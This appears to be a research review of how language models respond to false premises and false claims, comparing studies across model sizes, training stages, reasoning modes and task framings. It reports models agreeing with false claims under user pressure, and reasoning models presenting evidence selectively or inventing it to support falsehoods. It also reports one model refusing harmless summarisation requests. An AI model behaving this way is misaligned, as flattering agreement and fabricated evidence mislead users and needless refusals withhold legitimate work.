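InstructGPT's rate of disagreement fell by 22 points between the neutral requests and the mild ones, which showed some belief in the claim, while ChatGPT's fell by 4. Both models come from the same OpenAI line, and InstructGPT had already been through instruction tuning, so most of ChatGPT's advantage probably came from something OpenAI did later. Kaur and colleagues credit RLHF. That fits the jump in FreshQA, but OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT for conversation and kept updating it, perhaps with new data.

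GPT-4 was hardly better than ChatGPT when the user only wanted information. It disagreed with false claims one to three percentage points more often, but on neutral questions it also agreed with them slightly more often. Kaur and colleagues read 100 responses from each model that agreed with a false claim after a neutral question. GPT-4 agreed without reservation in 36 of its responses and ChatGPT in 11. GPT-4's advantage was clearest on writing requests, where it disagreed 11 points more often.

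The largest gap under pressure was between GPT-4 and Bing Copilot. When told to write something, GPT-4 agreed with 60% of false claims and Bing Copilot with 28%. Kaur and colleagues suggest that web pages anchored Bing Copilot's answers, since the pages stay the same however the user phrases the request. But when Bing Copilot agreed with a false claim without reservation, it was largely because the page it had found made the same claim.

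The absolute rates should be treated with caution because some of UPHILL's "false" claims look true. For example, UPHILL labels as false the claim that clubbed or curved fingernails can indicate a serious health problem. ChatGPT correctly replied that clubbing is commonly associated with lung and heart disease, but this counted as agreement with a false claim. The GPT-3.5 classifier, however, tended to overcount disagreement. Neither problem explains the change from one level to the next, because the claims and the classifier stayed the same.

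The results on true claims show that the models were partly following the user. InstructGPT agreed with 66.4% of true claims when the question was neutral and 93.7% when the user demanded an article. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 72.2% to 95.5%. Agreement rose on both true and false claims, so the models' higher accuracy on true claims did not mean they had become better at judging them.

When told to write about the invented claims, ChatGPT agreed with them 88% of the time, GPT-4 84% and Bing Copilot 71%. Human annotators found 82% of these claims absurd, but some are plausible, such as the claim that women who smoke are more prone to ovarian cancer. Search reduced Bing Copilot's agreement much less here, perhaps because few web pages discuss newly invented claims.

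Newer models still have this weakness in writing tasks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found that eight newer models corrected 80% to 99% of false claims presented alone, but 19% to 90% of those corrections disappeared when the same claims appeared in routine work requests. The requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, which explains some of the missing corrections.

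## What do comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show about size, training and task?

FreshQA's widest comparison of model sizes dates from 2023 and couldn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers newer models and includes the Tülu 3 checkpoints. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, some of them from FalseQA and (QA)².

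Kirichenko and colleagues' main scores are averages over six kinds of question. Only four of the benchmark's 30 question sets, counting subsets separately, contain false premises. Twelve contain questions that lack a necessary detail, such as a maths problem without its figures. The others cover unknown answers, opinions, unclear requests and facts that have changed. FreshQA is in the last group. Kirichenko and colleagues used it only to find questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024, so their FreshQA scores don't show how often models correct false premises.

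Individual scores vary widely around the averages. Meta's tuned model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 95% of questions about changed facts but on only 53% of those with false premises, its lowest score among the six kinds of question.

### Size mattered for some Llama models but not others

| Average abstention recall | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 43% | 57% |
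| Tülu 3 after DPO | 53% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 51% | 66% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 64% |

Among Meta's own tuned models, the 405B version scored 68%, only two points more than the 8B version, although it is about 50 times as large. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale has almost no effect on abstention.

The Tülu 3 models start from the same base models but don't fit that conclusion. After every stage of later training, the 70B version scored 14 or 15 points higher than the 8B version. The base models were 5 points apart, so most of the gap arose during later training. Perhaps larger models learn more from the same examples, as Hu and colleagues suggested for FalseQA. But Meta's 8B model matched the larger Tülu models, so a small model can do as well with different training.

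### What each stage of training changed

Instruction tuning raised average recall by 8 points in the 70B model and lowered it by 1 point in the 8B model. The small change in the 8B average combines larger gains and losses on different kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues report that recall rose on most kinds of question during instruction tuning and DPO, but that instruction tuning sharply lowered it on questions with missing details. They suspect that the training data contained few such questions. DPO raised average recall by 10 points at both sizes, and RLVR then lowered it by one or two points.

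Part of the improvement may come from training on similar questions. Tülu's training data include the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. AbstentionBench includes other CoCoNot questions, some with false premises, such as one about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The Tülu results therefore can't show what instruction tuning does without such examples. Google's Flan models, which were tuned on academic tasks, had improved very little on FreshQA's false premises.

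In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7B or 8B parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it could already answer, along with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. For example, one question asked which state was the first in the United States, and the paragraph argued for Virginia instead of the correct answer, Delaware. The score is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the wrong option.

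| Switched to the planted answer | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% |

These figures are for questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the paragraph in a separate user message. The rate also rose in all four models on the other two sets of questions. But when the paragraph appeared as an earlier message from the assistant, the rate at which Llama 3 8B accepted it fell from 66.4% to 47.0% after tuning. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models give more weight to what the user provides.

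This task differs from answering a false-premise question in two ways that could explain the result. First, the prompt told the model to answer "based on the document" without explanation, so a model that had become better at following instructions would choose the planted answer more often and could not include a correction. Second, the paragraph argued explicitly for the false claim, whereas a false-premise question presupposes it.

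The "tuned" versions had also been through more than instruction tuning in the narrow sense. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 models with repeated rounds of supervised tuning and DPO. The experiment shows that the whole process made models rely more on text from users, but not which stage was responsible.

### Models of similar size can differ widely

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 questions in German that wrongly place a politician at another party's conference. One question is whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a leader of the centre-left SPD, spoke at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers asked each model every question three times, and annotators judged the answers by hand.

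| Response to the false premise | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 84% | 16% | 2% |
| Unclear | 6% | 34% | 6% |
| Accepted | 10% | 50% | 92% |

The paper's running text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but its tables show that 50% is the share of premises Llama accepted.

Llama and Mistral are almost the same size, but Mistral accepted nearly twice as many false premises. Most of that difference came from Llama giving more unclear answers, which don't correct the user. GPT-4o did far better than both, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, and Llama and Mistral may also have been weaker in German.

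Sieker and colleagues meant all the premises to be obviously false, but GPT-4o rejected them more often when they sounded odd. It rejected 94% of those about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, and 74% of those about ordinary ones, such as giving a speech.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found a similar spread among even smaller models. They tested Apple's roughly 3B model, which runs on the user's device and is available to app developers. On 110 questions with false premises, it confidently made up an answer 69.1% of the time. The rate was 26.4% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B.

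An answer counted as confident if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Every answer Apple's model gave to these questions met that threshold, while any fabricated answers that the other models rated below 80 didn't count. Apple's model also ran on a laptop and had to answer in a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service. These differences make the exact gaps uncertain, but Apple's model clearly did badly, declining to answer or challenging the premise only 31% of the time.

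The same model refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three refused none, so its refusal rate wasn't low in general. A developer can evidently make a model refuse more often without making it better at detecting false premises.

### Why reasoning lowered one score and raised another

In AbstentionBench, average recall dropped most in models fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had an average recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model it was built from. The reasoning model s1.1 32B scored 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The average drop was 24 percentage points, compared with one or two points for Tülu after RLVR.

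In one example, s1.1 was asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the question gave neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. The model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned that information was missing, but it then tried various lengths and chose one of the four listed answers. Kirichenko and colleagues may have encouraged this by adding the words "Final Answer:" after the reasoning to make s1.1 finish.

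A missing detail is a different problem from a false premise. Even within AbstentionBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a lower overall average than GPT-4o but did better on (QA)² and on CoCoNot's false premises.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested false claims more directly. They combined UPHILL's health claims with claims about science and general knowledge, about 13,000 in all, and used UPHILL's five levels of request, from a neutral question to a demand for an article. They ran six models with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgements closely matched human annotators' on a sample of about 400.

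| Correct responses, without → with reasoning | False claims, all requests | False claims, writing demand | True claims, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 15.5% → 29.6% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 36.5% → 55.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 46.5% → 52.9% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 54.3% → 63.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
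| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 57.2% → 60.7% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 45.3% → 58.8% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

A correct response disagrees with a false claim or agrees with a true one. Reasoning raised average accuracy on false claims in all six models, by between 1.6 and 13 points. But when users politely asked for an article supporting a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed less often with reasoning (68.1%) than without it (73.6%).

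With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, so part of its improvement came from rejecting more claims of both kinds. GPT-OSS gained on both, which suggests that it became better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Without reasoning, the 32B Qwen model was 5 points better than the 8B model on false claims. With reasoning, the 8B model was about a point better on false claims but worse on true ones, so the 32B model was still more accurate overall, but not because it rejected more falsehoods.

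Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more decisive, meaning that they gave fewer neutral responses. This could explain both the losses in AbstentionBench and the gains on false claims, because decisiveness helps models reject false claims but hurts when the right response is that nobody can tell. Their results on partly true claims fit this explanation. A neutral response is correct for those claims, and reasoning lowered accuracy on them in four of the six models, including GPT-OSS, where it fell from 25.7% to 7.9%.

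The two studies also changed different things. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly compared models before and after reasoning training. Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on or off in the same model, which doesn't undo its training. Reasoning training could make a model worse at abstaining even if turning reasoning on helps it check a claim.

When reasoning models supported false claims, missing knowledge was often not the only cause. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 such responses from GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 32B. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always when the user wanted an article.

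### Corrections often disappear when the user sets a task

Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 300 false premises between January and March 2026. In all six models compared, the drop in corrections from neutral questions to demands to write something was larger than the average gain from reasoning.

| False premises corrected | Alone | Inside a work request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
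| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

One false premise was that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008. The car actually launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when asked simply to describe the car's features at launch. When the user asked for the same description for a literature review and told the model to include only what they had outlined, it wrote about the car's "public debut" in 2008.

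Llama 3.1 8B corrected almost every premise presented alone, although it abstained on only 53% of the false premises in AbstentionBench. Chen's premises were probably easier to spot. Nearly every model scored above 90% in the first column, so those results can't show much about the effect of size. In the second column, the 8B Llama did far better than GPT-5.1, perhaps because Llama follows output restrictions less closely. Within the Qwen family, the hosted Plus model beat the 9B model by 27 points. Plus is presumably larger, but its training may also differ.

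The scoring makes the effect of a single request look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues sent up to ten versions of each request and counted a correction as lost if the model plainly accepted the premise in any of them. If a model accepts a premise with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

In a separate test, apparently with one request per premise, GPT-5.1 plainly accepted 30% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%. At those rates, the chance of accepting a premise at least once in ten independent attempts would be 97% for GPT-5.1 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reported shares of lost corrections were 90% and 31%, so most of the difference between the two tests could come from the repeated attempts.

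The results also depend heavily on how strongly the user discourages comments. With a 50-word limit and no such instruction, GPT-5.1 plainly accepted 10% of the false premises. It accepted 61% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when the user asked it to state the claim as fact without caveats. That last request in effect forbids a correction, so the model could score well only by disobeying it. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to correction, because GPT-5.1 accepted about as many premises with a 500-word limit as with a 50-word limit.

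### Does the model still register the error?

The models corrected the same premises when these appeared alone, which is the simplest evidence that they had the relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 premises that it corrected when they appeared alone but accepted in a work request. They measured how improbable the words of each false claim were according to the model. These measurements had a correlation of 0.96 between the two settings, and the model's internal representations of the claim were nearly identical.

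Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both settings but fails to act on it. The measurements don't quite establish this, since the words could be unexpected in any setting because they are rare rather than false. Similar measurements for true claims with equally unusual wording would help separate the two explanations.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the model's internal state. They calculated the average difference between that state when the model was about to correct a premise and when it was about to accept one. Adding this difference while the model answered work requests restored corrections for 58.2% of the 134 premises. In a smaller comparison, adding the difference restored corrections for 50% of premises, while a random change of the same kind did so for only 10%. The model was therefore often still able to make the correction.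 However, the intervention also reduced accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%.

Telling the model to check facts was a less drastic remedy but also less effective. The instruction restored corrections for 20.5% of the premises in Qwen3.5-9B. On the same requests, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 39.6% without the instruction and 38.1% with it.
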